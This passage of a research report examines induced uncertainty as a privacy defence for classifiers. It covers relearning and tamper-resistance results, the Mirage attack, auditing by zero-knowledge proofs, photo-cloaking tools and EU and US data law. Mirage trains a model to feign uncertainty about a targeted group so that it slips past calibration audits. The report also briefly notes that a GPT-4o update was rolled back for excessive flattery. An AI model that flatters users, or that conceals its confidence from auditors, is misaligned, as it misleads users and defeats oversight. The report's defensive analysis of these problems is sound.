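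Chen and colleagues explain why some changes survive this kind of training better than others. In a linear layer, the update to a weight is proportional to the activity of the input it multiplies, so the weight does not change if that input is inactive on the new training data. A change confined to weights that matter only for the removed text will therefore survive training on other text, but may not survive if the attacker also has some of the removed text. The insurer has this advantage because it already has the birthmark photo.

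### Would induced uncertainty survive further training?

No published study appears to have tested relearning on a model with induced uncertainty. Ashiq and colleagues' attacks change the image but not the weights. The lack of such a test is a serious gap because the defence is designed for adversaries who have the weights.

The insurer could retrain the model in more than one way. Training it to call the birthmark "Melanoma" would produce a confident answer, but only because the insurer had supplied that answer. It would be more revealing to train the model only on ordinary labelled skin photos, then check whether it became confident about the birthmark again. A company might do this kind of training innocently, for example to adapt the classifier to its own cameras. If the training restored the model's confidence, the protection would fail without anyone attacking it.

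Results from training with Algorithm 1 suggest that this could happen. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet50's confidence distance fell from 0.906 to 0.170 in the first ten epochs, then rose to 0.561 by epoch 100. The CIFAR-10 version followed the same pattern. Confidence rose again even though every epoch still penalised it on the protected images. An insurer that fine-tuned the model on ordinary images would drop that penalty, so confidence might well return faster.

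The smaller ResNet8's distance on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.515 to 0.026 and showed no such rebound. This doesn't show that its uncertainty would survive without the penalty, but it suggests that whether uncertainty survives may depend on the network.

Induced uncertainty may also be easier to reverse than unlearning, at least for typical records. After unlearning, an attacker has to restore whatever the model learned only from the deleted data. Algorithm 1 instead makes the model unsure about a record even if it fits a pattern found in other people's photos, and training on ordinary photos does nothing to preserve that exception. This argument is weaker for unusual records, because an ordinary model might be unsure about them anyway.

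A useful test would be to fine-tune the protected model on different amounts of ordinary data and record its confidence and top class on each protected image. The original and retrained models should receive the same fine-tuning for comparison.

### Training against altered images

The most direct defence against altered photos is to include them in training. Hsu and colleagues developed RURK, a fine-tuning method that finds slightly altered copies of deleted images that the model still recognises and penalises the model for recognising them. They report that RURK reduces residual knowledge on standard image datasets. However, they measure recognition rather than confidence, so a model could pass by giving confident wrong answers.

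A provider could adapt the idea by running the 40-step attack on each protected image during Algorithm 1 and penalising confidence on the result. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, the protected images took up only 0.8% of training time, so the attack would add only about a third to the total if each step took about as long as an ordinary training pass on those images. It is unknown whether the model would keep its accuracy.

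Adding random alterations is less promising. The random-label method did this and failed on CIFAR-10, and random alterations rarely match those a gradient attack would choose.

Spreading uncertainty around one photo could also damage predictions about similar photos of other people. Ha and colleagues measured such damage in class unlearning by altering images of the removed class and comparing the model's predictions on them before and after unlearning. Their method, Spotter, trains the model to keep its original relative probabilities for the other classes near those images. A provider that induces uncertainty would have to decide how far the uncertainty should extend around each record, then check predictions for records just beyond that distance.

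### Changing the features

Spotter also tries to stop relearning by spreading out the removed images' features in the network's last hidden layer. It penalises the model when two images from the removed class have similar features, so that the average features of five images no longer represent the rest of the class. With a strong enough penalty, the prototype attack recovered 0.24% accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class, while accuracy on retained test images stayed at 94%. With a tenth of that penalty, the attack recovered 62%.

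The strong version also worked on CIFAR-100, where the attack recovered 3%. Adding the same penalty to SalUn cut recovery from 95.3% to 0.34%, but Ha and colleagues noticed that a small cluster of removed images remained. They say an attacker who happened to average images from that cluster could partly rebuild the class, but that an attacker with five random images would not know where to look. An attacker with more images and the weights could search for such clusters, so the near-zero result is specific to the attack they used.

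DECAF, a method from Le and colleagues, works using only the data being removed. It adds noise to those images, then trains the model to give their original class a lower probability and to spread its average prediction across many classes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0.10% in about ten seconds, compared with nearly 19 minutes for retraining. Accuracy on retained images was 79.4%, slightly above the retrained model's 77.3%.

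That average makes DECAF unsuitable for test-time privacy as it stands. If the model assigns each of ten images in a batch to a different class with complete certainty, the average prediction is perfectly even and satisfies this part of the loss, but an adversary gets a confident answer about every person. Algorithm 1 avoids this by measuring uncertainty separately for each record.

Spotter's scattering is also hard to apply to a single protected photo, because it works by separating images of one class from each other, and a single photo has no group to be separated from. The provider would instead have to move that photo's features away from every class, in every layer an adversary might read, without changing the features of similar photos.

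### Resistance to tampering

Some defences try to make a model resist further training. Chen and colleagues' Forget–Retain Pruning sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the removed text than for the retained text. On the small Llama model, the score for reproducing removed text rose from 0.055 to 0.104 after further training on both retained and removed data, compared with 0.742 for RMU. But the pruned model's general usefulness score was 0.384 before this further training, compared with 0.596 for a model trained without the removed text.

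Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, using questions about hacking as the removed material. After fine-tuning on retained data, the pruned model answered 41.7% of these questions correctly and the RMU model 55.2%. Pruning had lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 70.7%. A provider may not want this loss on top of the accuracy it already loses to induced uncertainty.

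Pruning may also work better for a body of text than for a single photo, because it looks for weights that respond mainly to the removed material. The classifier probably uses many of the same weights for a distorted birthmark that looks like melanoma as it does for real melanomas, so removing those weights would make it less accurate for patients who need it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review safeguards for models that anyone can download. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. Users have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

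Reported results are more encouraging for filtering data before training begins. Models that never learn an entire scientific field seem to resist later attempts to teach them its dangerous parts, although one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also works less well for narrow topics. It does little to help the person with the birthmark, because a skin classifier has to learn what melanoma looks like.

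Direct evidence on tamper-resistant training for induced uncertainty is therefore missing, and the nearest results come from language models. A realistic standard would compare the effort of restoring a confident answer with the effort of getting one elsewhere. If an insurer can download another skin classifier in a few minutes, making the protected model resist weeks of fine-tuning would add little. Resistance to a short, routine round of fine-tuning would matter more, because many companies adapt a model before they use it and may remove someone's protection without knowing it.

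## When induced uncertainty harms the person or someone else

A lender could use almost the same training as Algorithm 1 to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for them. The lender then sends them through a convoluted review or demands extra documents until they give up. The regulator sees few outright rejections, and the lender can claim it was being careful.

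The excuse is plausible because institutions often have good reason to abstain when a model's confidence is below a threshold.

### How Mirage works

The attack, called Mirage, trains a finished classifier further. The lender chooses a group, either by features such as age and type of loan or by supplying examples. For everyone outside the group, training uses ordinary cross-entropy. For group members, it uses the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and a target that leans slightly towards the correct label:

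- correct label: ε + (1 − ε)/K
- every other label: (1 − ε)/K

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the lender chooses, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. With three classes and ε = 0.15, the target probability is 0.433 for the correct label and 0.283 for each of the others. The correct label still has the highest probability, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong. The lender can still use the top class to see who is likely to repay.

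A more general version multiplies the two losses by 1 − λ and λ, so λ serves the same purpose as θ in Algorithm 1. If ε is zero, the target is an even split and the loss equals Algorithm 1's up to a constant factor. With a larger ε, Mirage needs the correct labels, which Algorithm 1 does not use for protected records. Mirage also targets a whole group, including people who have not yet applied, while Algorithm 1 works from a list of records.

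Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on a synthetic dataset and the four real datasets below. The credit model predicts whether someone will repay a loan, the Adult model whether someone earns over $50,000, and the UTKFace model a person's age band from a photo.

| Dataset | Group made uncertain | Share of data | Accuracy on the group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.61% | 93.73% |
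| Adult | Married, in a professional specialty job | 8.4% | 76.32% | 76.25% |
| UTKFace | White men | 22.9% | 61.68% | 61.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 91.98% | 92.15% |

Accuracy hardly changed, while confidence on the chosen groups fell towards the target, which for the credit model was a 0.6 probability for the correct answer. The group's confidence scores overlapped with everyone else's by only about 12%, so a lender could use a confidence threshold to separate out most of the group.

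### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

Under Mirage, the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. An auditor can look for this by running the model on a reference dataset with known answers and sorting the predictions into bins by confidence. If the predictions in one bin have an average confidence of 60% but are right 94% of the time, the gap is 34 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

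A lender that keeps its model private could report false confidence scores. Confidential Guardian, the remedy that Rabanser and colleagues propose, prevents this with zero-knowledge proofs:

1. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. For each reference record, it proves that the committed model produced the probabilities.
3. It proves whether the gap in every bin is below a public limit, α.
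4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

These proofs cover the reference records. To tie a particular refusal to the audited model, the lender would also have to prove that the same model produced that applicant's score.

In the bin that Mirage targeted, the gap was 0.114 for the credit model, 0.092 for Adult, 0.329 for UTKFace and 0.585 for CIFAR-100. Even with gaps this large, choosing α is difficult because it has to suit the model. Rabanser and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.03 as an example of a realistic allowance for the overall error, but the original UTKFace and CIFAR-100 models already had errors of about 0.067, so they would fail without any attack. The attacked credit and Adult models had overall errors of 0.029 and 0.023, so an auditor who allowed 0.03 would catch them only by checking individual bins. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to measure normal calibration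 error first.

Part of the detection result may also come from the extra training. Willows made up 1% of the CIFAR-100 images, so changing their confidence could raise the overall error by at most 0.02. The error rose by 0.116, so most of the increase came from other images. A useful comparison would be a model given the same amount of extra training without the attack.

Mirage also became harder to detect when the researchers removed members of the targeted group from the audit's reference data. An auditor who doesn't know which group the lender has targeted therefore needs broad reference data.

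Proofs can also take a long time to generate. At 0.42 seconds per record, proving the results for the 9,000 credit records would take about an hour. At an estimated 333 seconds per photo, the 4,741 UTKFace photos would take about 18 days. An open-weight model doesn't need these proofs, because the auditor can run it directly.

### Would the audit flag a protective model?

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their attack with ε set to zero, which is the even split that Algorithm 1 aims for.

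| Dataset | Calibration error, original | With Mirage | With an even split | Group accuracy, even split | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 51.3% | 50% |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 50.8% | 50% |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.081 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.070 | 6.1% | 5% |

The even split barely affected calibration, because accuracy fell to the level of guessing along with confidence. A model that is 5% confident and right 5% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A model with complete protection could therefore pass a calibration audit, and so could the model of a lender that used an even split against its applicants. An accuracy test on the group would catch that lender, but it would also flag records that the provider had protected at people's request.

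However, Algorithm 1 rarely produces an even split. The small MNIST network from the attack tests was 14% confident on protected images and right 71% of the time, a gap of 0.57, which is about the same as the one Mirage produced for willows. If an auditor's reference data included the protected images, the model would look like a case of Mirage.

A protective model could also fail on data that contain no protected records. Ashiq and colleagues applied Algorithm 1 to a CIFAR-10 ResNet50, whose confidence on test images then averaged about 80%, although it was right 90% of the time. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between those averages, so it was at least 0.10. The provider could correct this by sharpening all the model's probabilities, but that would also raise its confidence on the protected images.

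### Telling protection from abuse

A model's weights contain no evidence of consent to induced uncertainty. An auditor who finds unexplained uncertainty therefore has to ask who requested it, and would need records of the requests and of the errors that prompted them.

The pattern of uncertainty can help an auditor distinguish Mirage from genuine requests for protection. Genuine requests should concern scattered records with documented faults, while Mirage affects everyone who fits a description. The auditor could run the model on new applicants who resemble the uncertain ones but never asked for protection. If the model is uncertain about them too, the lender needs to explain why. This test would fail if the lender had targeted ten individuals, because the pattern would look the same as if ten people had requested protection.

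The risk also depends on whether the model's provider gains from uncertain predictions. In the Mirage example, the lender both trains the model and decides what happens to uncertain cases, whereas the provider of an open-weight skin classifier gains nothing when an insurer hesitates. The greatest risk is a lender that runs its own protection scheme, because it could quietly add people who never applied. As a safeguard, the lender could commit publicly to an encrypted list of those enrolled and let each person check privately whether they are on it.

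### When an uncertain answer leads to refusal

Under the formal threat model, the provider wins if the adversary can only guess, but an actual insurer might refuse anyone it is unsure about. If the insurer refuses cover when the probability of "Melanoma" is at least 0.5, the person with the birthmark gets cover because protection lowers that probability from 0.844 to 0.333. If the insurer instead covers only people whose probability of a harmless condition is at least 0.8, the same person is refused with or without protection.

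An even split is also far from neutral when one outcome is rare. In a lending model with two classes, an even split means a 50% chance of default. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% would reject the protected applicant, and the 50% would look like a finding about them. The provider could aim for the average default rate instead. If 4% of borrowers default, the model would give the applicant a 4% chance, which adds nothing to the average the lender already knows. But this would be a confident prediction of repayment, and the provider cannot know that it is harmless.

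Manual review can itself be a burden. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines what UK law implies for institutions that treat uncertain predictions differently. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit for two classes. A prediction split evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit, so it reaches any threshold an institution could set.

Sargeant and colleagues compare two responses to uncertain predictions. With "selective abstention", the institution hides the prediction, and a member of staff decides without it. With "selective friction", staff see the prediction alongside a yellow warning flag. Under abstention, some loan applicants wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement. Models are often less certain about under-represented groups, so these applicants may come disproportionately from groups protected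 by equality law. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this disadvantage can count as a detriment under the Equality Act 2010. They think both responses risk unlawful discrimination but consider friction easier to justify.

Their analysis concerns uncertainty that no one requested. For someone with a protected record, friction could be worse than hiding the prediction. The loan officer would see "high risk" with a yellow flag, even if that answer led by only a fraction of a percentage point. Automation bias could lead the officer to follow it despite the flag, and hiding the prediction would at least remove that influence.

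Human review may also help more when a record is wrong than in an ordinary credit decision. A loan officer generally can't predict better than the model whether someone will default. But an officer can ask for proof that an old debt is paid, and an insurer can ask for a new photo. The review helps only if the reviewer looks beyond the record, since the distorted photo may look like melanoma to a person too.

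### What a flat output reveals

Ashiq and colleagues do not count it as a violation if an adversary discovers that a record is protected, but the discovery can still affect how the adversary treats someone.

Suppose an insurer runs the skin classifier on 100,000 photos, 20 of which are protected. The model gives nearly even probabilities for all 20 and for 10 ordinary photos. Any photo with nearly even probabilities then has a two-in-three chance of being protected, so the insurer can infer that someone probably disputed it.

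A flat output can help or harm an applicant, depending on who can get protection. If providers protect only wrong records, a fair-minded insurer would take a flat output as a sign not to trust the photo, which helps the applicant. If people can also protect accurate records, the insurer may suspect that they have something to hide. Suppose 1% of all applicants have melanoma, but 4 of the 20 protected applicants do. An insurer that identified the protected group would put each member's risk at 20% and might refuse them all. The 16 without melanoma would then lose cover because their records were protected.

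Ashiq and colleagues' answer is therefore consistent with their threat model but too narrow for a provider deciding whether to offer protection. Making the outputs less conspicuous, as AdaProb does, would bring them closer to the original prediction, which may be the harmful one.

### Requests to protect a correct record

Someone with a real melanoma might ask a provider to protect their photo before they apply for insurance, and someone with a real criminal conviction might do the same before a job application. Algorithm 1 would work as well for them as for people whose records are wrong. In the security game, the provider is "notified" that certain records are corrupted, but Ashiq and colleagues do not describe how anyone would check this.

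False requests can be honest mistakes, since the FTC's credit study found that people are sometimes wrong about their own files. Someone could also request protection for another person's record, to interfere with that person's applications or to overload the provider. Algorithm 2's accuracy collapsed when the list reached 500 records, so too many requests could make a model inaccurate for everyone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a related attack in which outsiders poison a model's training data so that it abstains on many inputs.

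Protecting a correct record can harm other people. An employer might miss a conviction that matters for a job with children. It can also harm the person who asked for the protection. If a doctor later runs the same classifier on the photo of the real melanoma, the model gives no warning, because the doctor and the insurer use the same weights. The paper's statement on broader impacts mentions neither risk. It acknowledges only the danger that describing the threat might give adversaries the idea.

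A model provider is badly placed to judge these requests because it hasn't examined the patient or seen the court file. A doctor, a court or a credit agency has better evidence, so the provider could require confirmation from one of them. The organisation that confirms the error may then be able to correct its own record, which people in some places have a right to demand. Protection in the model would still help against copies that the organisation doesn't control, such as the photo the insurer scraped.

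Ashiq and colleagues also want to protect confidential data, which may be accurate, so a provider need not judge requests only by whether the data is true. A provider that accepted requests to protect accurate data would need a rule about which true facts an employer or insurer should not use. That decision is more for lawmakers than for whoever trains the model.

### Hiding a fact and faking one

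Making an adversary's prediction uncertain is different from making the adversary believe something false. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, measured this difference in text. In their example, a post about the writer's "first baby child" suggests an age of 25 to 30. Removing the phrase makes the age harder to guess, while changing the post to mention having a child during student exams might convince a reader that the writer is in their early twenties.

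The researchers used synthetic Reddit-style comments with labels for income, gender, age and relationship status. They told a language model either to hide one of these traits or to rewrite the comment to suggest a different value. A second model, acting as the adversary, then guessed the trait and stated its confidence.

The study scores accuracy and confidence separately. For each topic of conversation, the accuracy score is

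log₂(adversary's accuracy ÷ probability of the likeliest answer from the topic alone)

A score of 1 means the adversary was right twice as often as expected from the topic alone, and −1 means half as often. The confidence score uses the adversary's average stated confidence instead of its accuracy. The table converts the changes in these scores into percentages. Llama-3.3-70B was both the rewriter and the adversary.

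| Trait | Accuracy after hiding | Confidence after hiding | Accuracy after misleading | Confidence after misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −26% | −6% | −60% | +3% |
| Gender | −27% | −15% | −63% | −1% |
| Age | −10% | −5% | −52% | +1% |
| Relationship status | −33% | −9% | −80% | +1% |

Misleading the adversary made it get far more answers wrong but left it as confident as before. Paudel and colleagues count this as a failure, because an employer or advertiser may act on the false answer. Judging by accuracy alone would make misleading the adversary look like much the better protection.

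They also mistakenly describe some rises in confidence as statistically significant because the p-values were above 0.05. Their test looked for a fall in confidence, and failing to find one does not prove a rise. The results support the weaker claim that misleading text often left confidence unchanged. One exception was text rewritten by DeepSeek-R1-32B, which significantly lowered the adversary's confidence about income, gender and age. The confidence figures are also the adversary model's own estimates, which may be unreliable.

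The two scores also help to distinguish kinds of changes to a classifier. Forcing a wrong label is deception, because it lowers accuracy and can leave confidence high. Mirage lowers confidence and preserves accuracy. A true even split lowers both accuracy and confidence, but Algorithm 1 often leaves a model unsure and still right about half the time, which puts it between protection and Mirage.

For bad records, though, accuracy is better measured against the model's original prediction than against the person's true trait. Paudel and colleagues use the true trait, so they count a correct guess as a leak. But the harmful answer about the birthmark is false, and an insurer that became confident of the truth would have no reason to refuse cover.

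## Correcting the record, limiting access and binding the decision-maker

If the forum had kept a clear photo of the birthmark, the skin classifier would probably have predicted a harmless condition, and nobody would have needed to make it uncertain. Some remedies correct the record like this. Others control who can use a model, or what an insurer may do with the model's prediction. None of these remedies depends on a particular set of weights, so they could help no matter which classifier the insurer downloads. But few of them work against an insurer that runs its copy in private and refuses cover without giving a reason.

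### Correcting the source and its copies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date (Article 5(1)(d)). Under Article 16, a person can require an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. Article 18 lets the person freeze most uses of a disputed entry while the organisation checks it. A lender that respects the freeze cannot run its model on the entry until the check is finished.

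In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the reports that credit bureaus and background-check companies sell. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". When someone disputes an entry, the company normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. Companies must also leave most negative information out of reports after seven years, although convictions can stay.

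Correcting a record does not correct copies already sent to others. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the FCRA, the person the record describes has to ask for these notices. They go to employers who received a report in the past two years, but only to other recipients from the past six months, so a lender that bought the report eight months ago would not be notified.

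Germany's public insolvency register shows for six months that a court has released someone from their remaining debts, but an industry code let credit agencies keep that information for three years. It counted against people trying to borrow again. The Court of Justice of the EU announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that agencies may not keep such data for longer than the register does. This is a good remedy for outdated records because agencies must delete their copy when the register deletes the original, even if nobody notices an error.

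That rule is enforceable because everyone knows which agencies hold the data. The forum never sent the birthmark photo to the insurer, so it has no list of recipients to notify. Its server log might contain a cloud company's internet address. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, an organisation that must erase data it has published must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it, but the forum can't inform a company it can't identify.

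European law also puts a duty on whoever collects the copy. Under Article 14, an insurer that obtains someone's data from elsewhere must normally tell them within a month and name the source. That would solve the problem if the insurer obeyed, but if it didn't, it would keep the photo and the person would have no reason to suspect it.

### Dates and provenance

A record can include evidence of its history. Content Credentials, an open standard for images, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed hash to a photo. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. If the forum's software damaged the photo during upload, the file would no longer match the signed hash, and an insurer that checked would know it had been changed.

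An insurer couldn't tell from the mismatch whether the change mattered, because harmless resizing also causes one. Many websites strip the credentials when someone uploads a photo, and most photos never had any. If the insurer treated missing credentials as a sign of damage, it would reject nearly every photo on the web.

A signature proves who issued a record but not that it is true, so a credit bureau could sign a file that contains a stranger's debts. For outdated records, an expiry date is more useful. The web standard for "verifiable credentials" lets an issuer set one and publish a list of withdrawn credentials, so that a lender can check an old document before relying on it. But the software has to act on the date. Michigan's face search returned Robert Williams's expired licence photo even though the state had a newer one.

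The UK's data protection regulator advises organisations to record an AI system's output in someone's file as a statistically informed guess, not as a fact. A risk profile that read "Melanoma, 0.844, from an unverified forum photo" would give a later reader more reason to doubt the prediction than one that read only "Melanoma".

These measures all depend on the person who uses the record. A downloaded classifier accepts any image file, signed or not, so provenance helps a careless insurer that wants to avoid mistakes but doesn't stop one that wants an excuse.

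### Altering a photo before posting it

People can also change a photo so that models misread it. Unlike most protections, this change stays in the pixels when the insurer copies the photo to its own computer.

The best-known program of this kind is *Fawkes*, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020 to protect people from face recognition. Fawkes makes changes to a portrait that people can barely see, but that make a neural network's features for it resemble those of someone else. If a company builds a face-recognition model from such portraits, the model associates the person's name with the wrong features and fails to recognise an ordinary photo of them. Shan and colleagues reported that this worked at least 95% of the time. *LowKey* (Cherepanova and colleagues, 2021) used a similar approach against commercial face-recognition services.

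*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr, 2022) showed why the protection does not last. Someone alters a photo once, but the alteration has to work against every later model. A company that has collected the photos can wait for a better model, and newer models did overcome the alterations. It can also run the public program on its own photos and train a model to ignore or detect the alterations. Updating Fawkes would not help people whose photos the company already has.

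More recent work on art had a similar result. Artists use programs such as Nightshade to make changes to their pictures that are meant to disrupt the training of image generators. *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025) detects and removes these changes, and it recognised Nightshade's with 99.98% accuracy.

The person with the birthmark needs a slightly different defence, because the insurer only classifies the photo and doesn't train on it. An open-weight classifier makes this easier, since the person can download it and calculate which changes to the photo would lower its confidence. As a simplification, suppose the gap between the logits for "Melanoma" and "Benign Keratosis" is a weighted sum of the photo's 150,528 colour values (224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, on a scale from 0 to 1). If every weight is 0.001 in size, shifting each value by 0.0133 in whichever direction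 narrows the gap reduces the sum by 2, which closes the gap in the earlier example. The shift is about 3.4 of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. If the two logits meet at 3, the probability of "Melanoma" falls from 0.844 to 0.468.

Those changes are tailored to one classifier's weights. If another classifier had weights of the same size but unrelated signs, most of the shifts would cancel out and the sum would typically change by only about 0.005. Some of the effect would probably carry over between real networks, because those that learn the same task respond to many of the same patterns, but the person cannot know which classifier the insurer will use next year.

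In the original example, altering the photo would probably have done nothing. The photo was harmless until the upload damaged it, so the person had no reason to alter it beforehand, and the damage could have destroyed the alterations. A successful alteration could also mislead a doctor on the forum who ran the same classifier to help the person.

### Hosted models and open release

A provider that keeps its model's weights private and runs the model for its customers can check who they are, monitor them for misuse and enforce its rules, according to Casper and colleagues. It can also withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made it excessively flattering. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

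For someone with a bad record, the two kinds of release differ as follows.

| What someone might need | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| To block predictions on one photo | The provider can block it for all customers | Users can remove the block |
| To fix the model after release | The provider replaces it for everyone | Old copies stay in use |
| To find out who ran the photo | Possible if the provider keeps logs | No central log exists |
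| To see what the model predicts | The provider has to allow it | Anyone can run the model |
| To keep patients' photos in a clinic | The photos usually go to the provider | The clinic can run the model itself |

Logs are the most useful of these controls against an insurer that gives no reasons. A regulator could ask the provider whether the insurer had submitted the photo and what answer it received. To answer, the provider would have to keep either the photo or a fingerprint that still matches after the photo is resized. Over time, the provider would accumulate a record of which companies had looked into whose health, which is itself a privacy risk.

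Open release also has benefits here. Casper and colleagues note that it allows more independent research and testing and spreads power more widely. Researchers could not have tested induced uncertainty so thoroughly without access to models' weights, and an applicant can check an open-weight model's answer without asking anyone. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer gives partial access before publishing the weights. The developer could use that period to collect requests for protection, though people tend to discover a bad record only after it has harmed them.

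Hosting protects people only if insurers can't easily download a model that is about as good. Capable open-weight classifiers exist for skin photos, so an insurer that disliked the logs could switch to one.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the decision, whether the model behind it is hosted or downloaded. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

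Companies could once try to avoid the rule by dividing the work, with a credit agency saying that it only calculated a score and a bank saying that it made the decision itself. In the 2023 SCHUFA case (C-634/21), named after a German credit agency, the EU court held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in the bank's decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

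The ruling has consequences beyond credit. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information called it groundbreaking for AI-based decisions in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), and said that automated decisions must not play a decisive role. In principle, an insurer could not escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every "Melanoma" without looking at the photo, though proving that the employee never looked would be harder.

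The ruling does not make the publisher of an open-weight classifier responsible in the same way. SCHUFA calculated a probability about a particular person and sent it to a bank, whereas the publisher never processes the birthmark photo for the insurer. The insurer both calculates the score and makes the decision, so the duty falls on the party that is hardest to observe.

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained that she was entitled to know which of her data the check had used and how. A company can meet its duty to explain partly by describing how different data would have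 changed the result, but handing over the algorithm is not enough. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

To explain its decision usefully in the birthmark case, the insurer would have to identify the forum photo and say that it would have offered cover if the model had predicted a harmless condition. The applicant could then send a clear photo. The classifier's weights would be useless as an explanation. People often need the right to an explanation in order to use their right to correction.

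An insurer that gives no reasons must still tell an applicant who asks what data it holds about them and where the data came from (Article 15). It could lie, and the applicant would have trouble proving it. Regulators can demand documents and inspect computers, but they need some reason to choose that insurer.

These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the package would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise by the member states had apparently dropped the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that the European Parliament had yet to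 agree its own. Article 22 still applies as it stands until the two negotiate a final text.

### Whether a model provider has to change its weights

The GDPR probably could not force a provider to make its model uncertain about someone. Article 16 covers inaccurate personal data, and the skin classifier may contain no data about the person. The harmful answer comes from other people's photos and exists only when the insurer runs the model.

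The case is stronger if the model has memorised something about the person. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each model individually. Even if the model has memorised personal data, the law would more naturally require the provider to remove the data than to make the model produce an even split of probabilities. Those two goals can conflict, as explained in the section on certificates.

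The insurer's position is clearer. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, about a candidate's exam script, the EU court held that opinions and assessments can be personal data. By that reasoning, the word "Melanoma" in a risk profile is data about the applicant, who can ask the insurer to correct it. The insurer might reply that the entry is accurate because the model did predict melanoma, but that reply would be weak if the profile presented the prediction as a diagnosis.

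### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU AI Act adds duties for "deployers", the companies that use "high-risk" systems. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those for credit scoring, hiring, some police work, and risk assessment in life and health insurance. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when it is used to make decisions about them, and assign competent people to oversee it. If a deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An insurer would find it hard to defend using a scraped photo of unknown quality under that rule.

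None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the company can keep selling new copies of the same model without following those rules. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private insurer that leaves its software unchanged has no such deadline.

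Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an AI system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The right covers most Annex III systems and lets people ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even if a human took part in the decision, which makes it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

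It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that defines a high-risk system is in one of the delayed sections. A refused applicant could argue that the right applies if the system is listed in Annex III, but a company would reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

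### Credit-report law and the Eightfold case

The FCRA gives people strong rights when a company uses a "consumer report" against them. According to Fisher Phillips, a US employment law firm, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must send them a copy and a summary of their rights, then a further notice if it then rejects them. The applicant therefore sees the record before the final decision, when a correction can do the most good.

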